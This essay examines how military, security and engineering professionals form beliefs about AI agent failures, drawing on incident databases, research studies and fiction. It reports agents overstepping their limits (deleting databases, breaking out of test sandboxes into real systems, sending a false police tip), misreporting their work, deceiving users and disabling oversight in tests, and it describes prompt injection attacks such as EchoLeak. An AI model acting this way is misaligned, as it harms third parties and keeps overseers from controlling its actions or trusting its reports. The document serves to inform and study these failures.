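# How military, security and engineering professionals form beliefs about the ways AI agents fail

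## AI agents, their failures and the people who judge them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools and acting on its surroundings with limited human involvement. A chatbot can answer a question about flights, but an agent can also look up the fares, fill in the booking form and pay. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, and they write software, sort email, buy goods and look after computer networks. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a guide written by six government cyber security agencies from five countries, describes agents as increasingly used in critical infrastructure and defence.

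Many people who buy AI agents, guard them or work beside them know their own field well but know little about how a language model works. A practitioner here is a military, security or engineering professional who deals with AI agents but has no training in machine learning. Practitioners need some view of what an agent is likely to get wrong, and they form it from whatever is available, such as a film, a vendor's demonstration, a story from another company or the habits of their own trade. Researchers now keep records of how agents fail, so at least some of these beliefs can be checked.

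### One task, step by step

Suppose an administrator tells an agent to install a security patch on every laptop in a company. The language model chooses what to do next, and an ordinary program around it, the harness, carries out the choice by calling a tool. A tool is any function that fetches information or changes something, such as reading an inventory or running an installer. *Sapien* (2026), a paper on controlling agents, describes a cycle in which the harness gives the model its current context, which consists of the task and all previous tool calls with their results. The model then either chooses the next tool call or decides that the task is complete.

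For the patch, the model might start with a plan to get the list of laptops, try the patch on one, roll it out to the rest, check that it worked, and report back. It calls the inventory tool, and the harness runs the call and adds the list to the context. The model then picks a test machine from the list, calls the installer, reads the result, and continues for dozens or hundreds of turns. The administrator may see nothing between the first instruction and the final report.

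*How are AI agents used?* (2026) distinguishes an agent's autonomy, which depends on how someone configures it, from its action space, the set of things its tools let it do. For example, one administrator could have a patching agent ask before every installation, while another lets the same agent, with the same tools, run alone overnight.

An agent can make a mistake at any turn. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts these mistakes by four functions an agent has to perform, which are observing, understanding, deciding and acting. The patching agent might overlook the second page of the inventory, read "installed" as "working" when the laptop still needs a restart, decide to restart everybody's machine at eleven in the morning, or send the installer a malformed command. The categories describe visible faults in behaviour, without assuming that a model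 thinks as a person does.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced 95 failed runs back to the earliest fault that led to the failure. The fault usually came well before anyone could notice it, at a median of 18 per cent of the way through the run. In 68 of the runs, something in the log contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on that evidence in only 7. An AI model did the tracing, and nobody has yet measured its agreement with human annotators, although it placed the fault within one step of an existing human label in 59 per cent of the runs that had one. The runs were question-answering and programming exercises in closed test environments, conditions that differ from those on a live company network.

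### The main failure modes

A failure mode is a recurring way in which a system goes wrong, described by its mechanism and not by the damage done. The same damage can have several causes. A wiped disk may follow from a misread instruction, from an attacker's hidden text or from a typing error in a file path, and each calls for a different precaution. These are the main modes, with a place where each could enter the patching task:

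- Compounding error: an early mistake becomes the basis of later steps. The agent starts from an out-of-date inventory, and every later count and retry inherits the gap.
- Scope violation: the agent goes beyond what its users permitted or asked for. It meets a firewall rule that blocks the download, and rewrites the rule.
- Destructive action: the agent deletes or overwrites something that nobody can easily restore. It needs disk space for the patch and clears a folder of someone's files.
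- False report of completed work: the agent claims results that its own records do not support. It reports 400 patched laptops when the installer confirmed 310.
- Prompt injection: an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, and the agent follows them. A support ticket about the patch contains a line telling the agent to fetch a different file.
- Reward hacking: the agent meets the measured objective in a way its designers did not intend. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that must maximise uptime and disables security updates to avoid reboots.
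- Scheming: the AI system covertly pursues goals that its users or developers did not give it. The agent leaves itself a hidden login, so that it can go on running after the administrator replaces it, and keeps this out of its report.

Real cases are often less tidy than the list. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was, copy the code and start a server. The agent had administrator rights in the company chat and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied. No attacker was involved. The renaming was a scope violation, and the agent's wrong belief about who had received the message compounded it.

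*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases from outside the laboratory. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen on his card for about $31. A coding agent in the programming tool Cursor deleted a production database and its backups in roughly nine seconds, too quickly for anyone to step in.

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is a well-known case of prompt injection. Ezell and colleagues report that researchers showed one email with hidden instructions could make the assistant disclose confidential data without any action by the user. Microsoft then fixed the flaw. Agents can also disclose data when people with no authority over them simply ask. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a set of agents complied with most requests from such people, in one case disclosing 124 email records.

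False reports are common where researchers have counted them. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against the agents' own logs and found that 162 (37 per cent) contained at least one false or unsupported claim. In one session an agent changed how a program set up its database and assured the user, without verifying it, that the missing tables would now exist. The same errors came back because each chunk of database commands began with a comment, which made the agent's new routine discard them all.

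The database case shows no sign of the concealed goal that scheming requires. Most evidence for scheming comes from tests designed to look for it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. These experiments show that the behaviour is possible under such instructions, but they don't measure how often it occurs in ordinary office use.

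Many engineers will know the arithmetic of compounding error from reliability work. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all *n* steps succeed with probability *pⁿ*. At 94.9 per cent per step, twenty steps should all succeed about 35 per cent of the time. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on long chains of dependent software calls, included a model that scored 94.9 per cent on single segments. That model completed 72.7 per cent of the twenty-part chains. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which does not recheck every earlier step in a chain, and part is probably real competence.

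Other evidence points the opposite way. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) cites an experiment by Jin and colleagues on sequences of software bugs, in which agents fixed 58.9 per cent of bugs when each one started from correct code and 36.5 per cent when they had to build on their own earlier changes. Both results undermine the assumption that steps are independent. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, treats the formula as a useful baseline but suggests that runs either go well or fail badly, with no reliable way yet to predict which. Engineers who expect a slow, even decline over a long task may therefore be watching for the wrong pattern of failure.

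### Who decides, and on what belief

Practitioners' beliefs about what will fail affect whether they buy an agent, what permissions they give it, how closely they supervise it, and what rules they write for everyone else who uses it.

The Australian Signals Directorate describes a scenario that involves several agent failures. An organisation buys an agent to handle procurement and, for convenience, gives it broad access to the finance system, email and contracts. It reviews those permissions only once, at the start. An attacker later compromises a minor tool connected to the agent, gains the agent's access, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action. The people who set this up had presumably asked whether the agent was good at procurement, but they had not asked what somebody else could do with its permissions.

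Wang, Zhu and colleagues write that supervision often means either letting the agent run and reading the result or approving every step, which is a crude choice. Someone who thinks agents fail mainly through outside attack may filter what the agent reads and then leave it alone, while someone who expects the agent itself to make bad decisions will want approval before anything irreversible. After a failure, a software engineer may well assume that restoring an earlier saved state will undo it, as it often does with a database. Wang, Wen and colleagues examined 95 failed runs and found that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, and a restored agent would have repeated it.

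Some developers of agent products are borderline members of this group. A developer can build an agent around a model that another company trained, by connecting tools and writing instructions, so someone with that job may or may not have studied machine learning. In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 such developers at IBM and found that their awareness of risk depended on their own judgement, their experience with earlier AI systems that were not agents, and what nearby colleagues happened to know. An officer or a network administrator works under much the same limits, although the developer works more closely with the technology.

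### Attitude, mechanism and frequency

Surveys about AI often merge attitudes, beliefs about mechanism (what fails and why) and beliefs about frequency. A security manager who says "I don't trust it" about a new agent is expressing an attitude. If the manager adds "it will fail because someone will plant instructions in a document", that is a belief about mechanism, and "that will happen to about one company in fifty this year" is a belief about frequency.

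No record of failures can refute a person's trust or distrust of a system. A person may distrust a reliable system for good reasons, such as the cost of a single error, and may use a system without trusting it in order to meet a deadline. Yang and colleagues cite Baltes and colleagues, who separate trust from trustworthiness and advise against treating people's reliance on a tool as a sufficient measure of their trust in it. A survey that finds soldiers or engineers wary of agents therefore does not establish whether their beliefs about agents are correct.

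Checking a belief about why an agent failed takes more than a failure label. Wang, Wen and colleagues labelled 44 failed runs "incorrect verification", but the original faults in those runs were of five kinds, including invented facts, poor decisions and garbled handovers between agents. A practitioner who said "the checking failed" would be correct in all 44 cases but might still fix the wrong thing.

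Checking a belief about how often a failure happens requires a denominator, the number of occasions on which it could have happened. Yang and colleagues have one because they drew sessions at random and counted the reports with false claims, though their figure holds only for the kind of programming sessions they sampled. An incident database, a curated public collection of reported failures or harms, normally has no denominator. Wang, Zhu and colleagues built their study on two such databases and warn that their counts describe what people reported, not how often each failure occurs in use.

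### From an example to a judgement

Professionals can form a belief about agents in four steps. They get an example from a source, remember part of it, interpret that part through professional habit, and reach a judgement. This is a working model, not an established psychological law, but it helps to locate where a belief went wrong.

A professional might hear about the deleted database from a news story or a colleague. A month later, they may remember that the deletion took nine seconds but forget what access the agent had and where the backups were. They may then assume the kind of cause they are used to seeing. A security analyst might blame excessive permissions, an officer a subordinate acting without orders, and a software engineer a missing test. Each could still reach a sensible judgement about the next purchase, but could miss what actually went wrong because they had forgotten the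 detail that would have settled it.

People also judge how common a failure is by how easily examples come to mind, a habit called availability. Someone whose neighbour was burgled last month will probably estimate a higher local burglary rate than someone three streets away, although the same police figures apply to both. People repeat stories about an agent wiping a database, but seldom about an agent's report overstating what a test covered, so one would expect practitioners to overestimate how common the first kind of failure is relative to the second.

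Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. A weather forecaster who gives a 30 per cent chance of rain on a hundred days is well calibrated if it rains on about thirty of them. Yang and colleagues found a false claim in 37 per cent of the coding agent reports they sampled. A supervisor who had given each of those reports a 5 per cent chance of containing one would have been badly calibrated, though 5 per cent might be about right for another agent doing other work.

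## What the record of agent failures contains

Several records of agent failures can help check such beliefs. They draw variously on news reports, security researchers' disclosures, screenshots that users post, and AI companies' logs, and the kinds of failure each record contains depend largely on which of these sources it uses.

### How a failure gets into a collection

The AI Incident Database and the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository are the two main open collections of AI incidents. When Wang, Zhu and colleagues copied them on 17 June 2026 for their study of agent failures, the AI Incident Database held 1,505 records and AIAAIC held 2,249. Human editors curate both from publicly reported cases in which a deployed AI system of any kind caused harm or drew controversy. Each entry summarises the case and links to the press reports behind it.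 The OECD runs a third collection, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses software to group news stories about the same event. It also includes hazards, meaning events that could plausibly lead to harm.

All three depend heavily on what journalists think worth reporting. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) argues that this favours cases that are novel or emotive, have a human story, or involve measurable harm such as a death, and that technical failures tend to be left out. An agent that tells an engineer a test passed when it never ran will not make the news, though such false reports were common in the sessions that Yang and colleagues sampled. Entries can also appear weeks or months after the event.

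Even collections that rely on the same press coverage include different cases. Wang, Zhu and colleagues took the incidents with "agent" in the title, 20 from AIAAIC and 16 from the AI Incident Database, and found only six in both. This overlap is not a sound basis for estimating how many agent incidents went unrecorded. Ecologists estimate a fish population by counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch, and the same calculation here would give a total of about 53 incidents, but the method needs independent, random catches. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, reject the inference for their own collection because their sources overlap and were not sampled at random, so the number of undisclosed events cannot be estimated from the duplicates.

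To build the registry, Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, software vulnerability advisories, vendors' disclosures, academic demonstrations and court records. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, leaving 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and 5 September 2026. Every record needed a source they could retrieve and a verbatim quotation establishing the event, and they excluded 52 leads that lacked these. The quotation proves that somebody made the claim, but not that every detail of it is true. They also left out deepfakes, disputes over training data and most cases of people getting a chatbot to produce forbidden text.

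One curator made or settled the labels, and a second person reviewed all of them while able to see the first person's choices, so there is no measure of how far two people working separately would agree. The compilers work at Anaconda, a software company, and disclose that it sells agent-security products. This conflict of interest could have influenced which cases they collected and how they labelled them. It gives them a reason to overstate attacks on agents, but one of their main findings concerns failures without an attacker, which is slight evidence that they did not.

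### Harm that happened and harm that someone demonstrated

The registry lists EchoLeak, the prompt injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, as a demonstrated capability because nobody documented harm to a customer. It lists a coding agent's deletion of a live database on the platform Replit as realized harm because a real party suffered the consequence. Kumar and colleagues separately label how each case became public, and this label and the one for harm together explain most of what the registry contains.

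| How the case became public | Records | With realized harm |
|---|---|---|
| In the wild: someone observed an attack or attempted attack | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure: no attacker triggered it | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure: someone reported a weakness in a product already on release | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration: researchers showed that a failure was possible | 86 | 3 |
| All records | 487 | 184 |

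Realized harm occurred in 179 of the 202 field records (in-the-wild cases and safety failures), but in only 5 of the 285 vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations. The overall share of 38 per cent therefore depends mainly on how many cases of each class were included. If researchers had published twice as many findings, with still only 5 involving realized harm, the share would have dropped to about a quarter without agents being any safer.

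Many of these records are not about an agent doing something wrong. In 69 the AI system was the target, in 36 a person acted on its output, and 44 concern physical autonomous machines that do not use generative AI. When Kumar and colleagues narrowed the registry to generative systems that acted themselves, 336 records remained, and 81 of them (24 per cent) involved realized harm. One security researcher's website supplied 75 of the 336, none of which involved realized harm. If the ten largest sources are excluded, the share of records with realized harm rises to 40 per cent.

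Of those 336 records, 94 come from the field: 56 attacks or attempted attacks and 38 no-adversary failures, which no attacker triggered. Thirty-four of the no-adversary failures caused actual harm. Across the registry, no-adversary failures include agents running destructive commands and publishing material nobody had told them to publish.

The registry's figures are weak evidence that autonomy makes agents more dangerous. Realized harm appears in 8 per cent of the records about assistants and 54 per cent of those about fully autonomous agents, but only 7 of the 83 assistant records came from the field, compared with 33 of the 59 records about fully autonomous agents. Among field records alone, the shares are similar, at 6 of 7 for assistants and 30 of 33 for fully autonomous agents. Most of the assistant records are researchers' findings about products, and such findings seldom involve a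 victim. Kumar and colleagues draw no conclusion about the effect of autonomy.

### Twelve breakdowns between people and agents

Wang, Zhu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University classified incidents by what went wrong between an agent and the people using or encountering it. They searched AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database by product name, by the databases' own "agentic" tag and by the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. Of 950 candidates, they kept 695 in which a deployed agent had caused an actual failure or harm. They also checked 280 of the 2,775 records that their search had not returned, and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, they missed roughly 230 relevant records, although all 23 fit the existing categories.

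Their broad definition of an agent includes companion chatbots, voice assistants and Tesla's Autopilot. In 453 incidents the user took part at each step, which they call low autonomy. In the other 242 the system worked on its own between points of human involvement, and these systems are closer to AI agents in the stricter sense. One incident can involve several of the 12 failure modes.

| Failure mode | Incidents at low / high autonomy | What changes as autonomy rises |
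|---|---|---|
| Unclear role: people do not know that they are dealing with an AI, or what role it has | 63 / 25 | People also mistake whose authority the agent's actions carry |
| Unclear provenance: people cannot tell where information came from or whether anyone checked it | 184 / 40 | The agent finds, alters and passes on information in steps that nobody sees |
| Limited visibility: users cannot see what the agent is doing, has done or will do next | 19 / 19 | A whole course of background work is hidden, where before it was one action |
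| Insufficient control: users cannot easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 45 / 36 | Users must set limits beforehand or stop work already under way |
| Boundary violation: the agent goes beyond what the user meant to delegate | 170 / 91 | The excess reaches other applications, people and tasks |
| Undetected failure: nobody notices an error before it has effects | 114 / 38 | The agent builds later steps on the error |
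| No timely intervention: people see the failure but have no chance to stop it | 6 / 54 | The agent finishes a consequential action before anyone can react |
| Failed intervention: an attempt to stop the agent or take over does not work | 25 / 17 | The agent goes on acting while people try to stop it |
| No effective repair: people cannot undo or correct the result | 22 / 20 | People have to reverse an action, which is harder than correcting a statement |
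| Behavioural drift: behaviour moves away from the agent's role or the user's wishes over time | 43 / 13 | Decisions wander from the goal as the agent accumulates context |
| Overextended authority: permission for one purpose carries over to others | 16 / 28 | The agent makes decisions with old permissions, where before it mostly disclosed data |
| Unhealthy dependency: people rely on the system for support or judgement | 49 / 5 | Users stop supervising a system that usually works |

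All 12 failure modes occur at both low and high autonomy, and Wang, Zhu and colleagues conclude that autonomy changes the form a failure takes more often than the type of failure. Their sample weakens this conclusion, because they built the categories from mostly low-autonomy incidents and acknowledge that a set weighted towards autonomous agents might have produced different ones. The high-autonomy cases are also mostly more recent, so some of the differences between the two levels may come from newer products.

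The individual cases are more useful than the totals to someone planning a deployment. A director of alignment at Meta, whose work is to keep AI systems doing what people intend, watched an agent start deleting her email in bulk. She repeatedly told it to stop from her phone, but it deleted more than 200 messages before she reached her computer and ended the process. Another agent, while exploring a gym's booking system, removed a member from a waiting list and could not restore the place. The member had no connection to the agent or its user. The website-building agent Lovable wrote an access check with reversed logic, so it admitted the people it should have blocked. More than 170 applications were released with the fault, and one exposed 18,697 user records.

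The Amazon Kiro outage is the main example of overextended authority. According to the AIAAIC entry that Wang, Zhu and colleagues used, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was assigned to fix a bug in December 2025. It inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. It then deleted an environment to rebuild it, and one of Amazon's cloud services in mainland China was down for about 13 hours. Amazon later tightened its review requirements.

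Shaffer Shane and colleagues include the same outage in a collection of scheming-related incidents. They note that the full details are not public, and that a failure to foresee consequences may explain it better than a covert goal. The outage therefore appears as a failure of delegated permissions in one study and as possible evidence about scheming in another. The deleted email also appears in both collections, so anyone who combined them would count each incident twice.

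### Scheming in posts by users

Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, funded by the UK AI Security Institute, looked for AI scheming in ordinary use instead of in tests. They collected 3.39 million posts made on X between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. Each post mentioned AI and either scheming or a reaction such as shock, and contained an image or a link to a chat.

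A cheap language model discarded about 95 per cent of the posts and left 183,420, which the paper describes as transcripts. A stronger model then scored the evidence in each from 0 to 9. It gave 895 posts a score of 5 or more, and merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents. On a trial set of 52 posts, the model's scores agreed with the consensus of two human reviewers slightly better than the reviewers agreed with each other (0.77 against 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement).

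The paper's title overstates what was counted. An agent that openly disobeys an instruction counts as "scheming-related." Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, the lowest qualifying score, and only 30 scored 7 or more. The only incident that scored 8 involved an agent that had submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When a volunteer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post attacking him, which was alarming and unrequested but not covert.

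Other incidents do involve deception. One agent, asked to start up another company's model, failed and then pretended to be that model for seven hours. In several of these cases, part of the evidence is the agent's confession, which deserves some suspicion because a language model will often produce a motive when an angry user demands one. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that most of the harms were limited or recoverable, and that the severe ones were hard to attribute to a deliberate, hidden aim.

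The figure most likely to be repeated is the 4.9-fold rise in incidents, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. An increase in general online discussion explains only part of this, because posts that passed the first screen rose 1.7-fold and posts complaining about AI rose 1.3-fold. Several new agent products also came out in the same months, including OpenClaw, an open-source agent involved in some of the most dramatic cases. More people were probably running agents with access to their files and email, and more of them may have learned that a screenshot of a misbehaving agent attracts attention. The paper lists better models, wider use, changed reporting and changed behaviour as possible causes, but does not establish which were responsible.

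Reliance on user posts also affects which failures appear in the record. People on X are more likely than most to work in technology, and they post what surprises them. Users can't post about false statements they never notice, and confidentiality rules keep some employees from posting, which probably excludes most military and infrastructure work. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think the true number of failures is almost certainly higher than their count, but nobody can determine how much higher without the AI companies' own monitoring data.

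### Models acting on real systems, July to October 2026

In the summer of 2026 two AI companies published failures from their own testing. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. According to Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, the models were trying to get the solutions to the security test they were taking. The disclosure led Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to search its own logs, and it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July.

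Anthropic's staff reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that a model had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems in six of them, which made up three incidents. In these tests, a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the company that built the tests meant that they did.

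The three models behaved differently as signs accumulated that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that the internet around it was staged and published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed in about an hour. An unreleased research model worked out that its target was real and stopped. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed nothing.

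Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because its own instructions had told the models that everything was simulated. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) added two faults in the models themselves. In a fuller assessment on 9 September, Anthropic named these as biased reasoning, which is reading the evidence selectively in ways that justify continuing, and recklessness, which is pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

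Anthropic changed its view because of experiments in which its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original log and edited what it was shown. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed fresh copies of the model the same results one at a time, without the earlier history, and these copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed on the basis of what Claude said it believed.

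The same assessment disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed because a set of logs was overlooked. A search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide evidence, so these incidents are better described as scope violations than as scheming. Some doubt remains about Mythos 5, because an analysis of its internal workings weakly suggested that its statements were more confident than its internal state. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people interpret these findings, and it has agreed to let METR, an independent evaluation organisation, investigate.

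Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes 19 actions against third parties that outside testers found during British safety tests. An OpenAI spokesperson said a separate incident had happened with reduced safeguards, in conditions unlike ordinary use. That is a fair point about all the incidents up to then, in which people had told a model to attack something.

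Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) also covers more ordinary work. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and evaded limits in their own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the real-world impact was minimal.

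Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The model was inventing example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out, and one of those pages was about the murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) adds that the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page gave no description. Its instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms. The tip ended up as spam, and no investigator received it. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

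The model had a loosely worded task and an incomplete list of prohibitions, and nobody had attacked it or asked it to hack anything. An agent in an office could easily be given similar instructions.

The public collections are slow to include such disclosures, and they can keep an explanation that the source has since changed. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), dated 1 September, gives misconfigured test environments as the cause, although Anthropic had named the two faults in its models the day before. The Agent Incident Registry closed its collection on 5 September, and the studies by Wang, Zhu and colleagues and by Shaffer Shane and colleagues stopped earlier, so none of the three could include the Philadelphia tip.

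### Why the counts do not give a failure rate

Public collections lack the denominator of a failure rate, which here is the number of agent runs, and they have only part of the numerator, the number of failures. The number of incidents in a collection can be written as a product:

*N = R × f × d × p × c*

*R* is the number of agent runs, *f* the share that fail, *d* the share of failures that someone notices, *p* the share of noticed failures that are made public, and *c* the share of public cases that the compilers find and accept. Only *N* is known. Suppose that between the first and last months of the X study the number of runs doubled and users became 1.7 times as likely to post about a failure, while *d* and *c* stayed the same. The failure rate would have risen about 1.4-fold rather than 4.9-fold. If runs had instead grown fivefold, the failure rate need not have risen at all.

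This is why Kumar and colleagues refuse to calculate failure rates from the registry or use it to rank vendors. A company with a good disclosure programme contributes more records than a secretive one and so looks worse. People seldom publish accounts of agents that a safeguard stopped, so the registry contains few examples of precautions working. In 390 of the 487 records, the sources do not show how any safeguard performed, so readers cannot use the registry to determine whether approval steps, for example, prevent harm. Kumar and colleagues point out that NASA also warns that reports to its voluntary air safety system cannot be used to estimate how often events occur.

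Unreported failures make the record less representative, because they are unlikely to be a random sample of all failures. A company that catches its agent's mistake before any customer notices has little reason to announce it. Other failures go unnoticed by everyone. The organisations that Claude broke into learned of it from Anthropic, which found out only because OpenAI's disclosure had prompted a search.

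An AI company can do better, because it can count its own runs. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. But the 141,006 runs include all the security tests Anthropic reviewed, and a model must have had both an open connection and trouble reaching its intended target in far fewer of them. When Anthropic's researchers simulated such a situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30 per cent. An administrator can't use either the overall rate or the simulation rates to predict how often an agent will overstep on their own company's network, because the work, permissions and safeguards would all be different.

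## Beliefs learned from fiction

Most practitioners had seen an AI go wrong in a film long before they worked with one. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), a spaceship's computer kills astronauts who plan to disconnect it, and in *The Terminator* (1984), a military computer network sets out to exterminate humanity. Both machines pursue their own purposes against the people who built them, and the spaceship's computer hides its plan, so it is an early portrayal of scheming. Ordinary mistakes, such as reporting a test that was never run, are less suited to film. If people take their beliefs about AI from fiction, they probably overrate scheming and underrate ordinary mistakes. Psychologists have studied whether people learn beliefs from fiction, but mostly with stories that aren't about AI.

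### How a story leaves a belief behind

The usual explanation for beliefs learned from fiction is that readers and viewers who are absorbed in a story don't stop to check its claims, and later remember a claim but not where it came from.

Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, call this absorption "transportation" and describe it as attention, imagery and feeling all focused on the story. They gave 97 students a nine-page account, adapted from a true one, in which a psychiatric patient stabs a girl to death in a shopping mall. Some students read a copy labelled as a newspaper report, and others read one labelled as a magazine short story. The students then answered questions on related topics, such as how often people die in stabbings, and rated how absorbed they had been.

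The more absorbed half of the students gave higher estimates of violence than the less absorbed half, averaging 11.35 against 10.26 on an index built from two eight-option questions. The label made no reliable difference, and about a third of the students afterwards named the wrong label or did not know which one they had read.

A gap of one point is small, and it might arise because fearful people find a murder story more absorbing. Green and Brock tested this explanation with 50 students whose beliefs they had measured five to nine weeks before the reading. The earlier beliefs did not predict absorption. In a later experiment with 258 students, they used reading instructions to reduce absorption, and the story then had less effect on beliefs.

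For the second step, weak checking, they had 69 students read the murder story and then circle anything that rang false. The more absorbed readers drew 4.13 circles on average, and the less absorbed drew 10.52. Absorption may have suppressed their doubts, or noticing implausible details may have made it harder to stay absorbed. Some of the students had been told to look for words too difficult for a fourth grader, and several said they had got caught up in the story and been unable to do it.

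Stories can pass on specific facts as well as general impressions. Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003), in *Learning Facts From Fiction*, had people read short stories containing correct and incorrect facts and then take a general knowledge test. Readers used both kinds of fact in their answers, and did so more often when they had read the stories more than once. They were aware of drawing on the stories, but they also became more likely to believe that they had known the facts before the experiment, even when these were wrong answers that people rarely gave without reading the stories.

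Professionals' greater knowledge may not protect them from picking up errors from fiction. *Creating illusions of knowledge* (2013) tested people's general knowledge before exposing them to errors in stories. They later repeated the errors just as often for facts they had known as for facts they had not, even where they had first given the right answer with the highest level of confidence. General knowledge questions are a poor stand-in for what a network engineer uses every day, so the result does not show that the engineer would absorb a film's mistakes about networks. It does suggest that knowledge offers no protection when people don't apply it while following a story.

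In *Learning errors from fiction* (2006), telling students that the stories they read contained errors did not reduce their reliance on the stories. Neither did giving them easier stories, which left more attention free for checking. Their reliance decreased, but did not disappear, when they had to press a key at each error they noticed.

The third step, forgetting the source, would explain why a story's influence might grow with time. Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, gave 58 people a story about a kidnapping in which characters make 16 claims about the real world, half of them true and half false. One false claim was that exercise weakens the heart and lungs. Another 23 people read an unrelated story for comparison. On a nine-point scale, false claims lowered agreement with the truth by 0.34 points among readers tested immediately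 and by 0.61 among those tested two weeks later. Appel and Richter think readers are at first wary of the claims because they know the story is fiction, but forget this wariness sooner than they forget the claims. They did not test this explanation directly, and one experiment with 81 people is weak evidence that the effect grows over time.

There is also evidence against absorption being the main reason people pick up beliefs from fiction. In *Learning misinformation from fictional sources* (2015), people picked up more errors from a list of sentences than from a coherent story, although they rated the story as more engaging. They picked up more errors from the story when they had to fill in missing letters as they read, which forced them to look at individual words. This may be compatible with the evidence for absorption if readers who follow a plot closely take in its general lesson but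 miss many of its details.

A film about AI may leave viewers with a rough idea of how machines go wrong more often than with a technical error about computers. Gander, Szita and colleagues (2023), in *Memory of Fictional Information*, review the research on memory and conclude that people mostly keep fact and fiction apart, with some failures. A viewer who knows the Terminator is not real could still come away expecting a failing AI to show hostile intent. An administrator with that expectation might watch a software-patching agent for signs of rebellion but never check its total of 400 patched laptops against the installer's log. The experiments make this plausible, but they used students and general readers, and none of them concerned AI.

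### Novels and television in government

The political scientists J. Furman Daniel and Paul Musgrave applied this psychology to government in 2017. In passages that appear in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *How Tom Clancy Novels Shaped American Foreign Policy* (2018), they call the mental construct that people build from a story "synthetic experience". People later use it much as they would use a memory or something from a textbook. Their main example is Tom Clancy, the American author of military thrillers.

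Clancy's *Red Storm Rising* describes a non-nuclear war in Europe between the United States and the Soviet Union. Senator Dan Quayle cited it as proof that anti-satellite weapons were useful, and a congressman who wanted support for American shipping said the novel probably had more impact than any charts his side could produce. President Reagan read it to prepare for the 1986 Reykjavik summit with Mikhail Gorbachev, and recommended it to Margaret Thatcher as a guide to Soviet intentions. The historian Benjamin Griffin argues that the book gave Reagan part of his confidence in proposing to abolish nuclear weapons, because its story suggested that the West could win without them. *The Good Guys Win* (Griffin, 2018) argues more broadly that thrillers, westerns and science fiction helped Reagan put information in context and imagine the near future.

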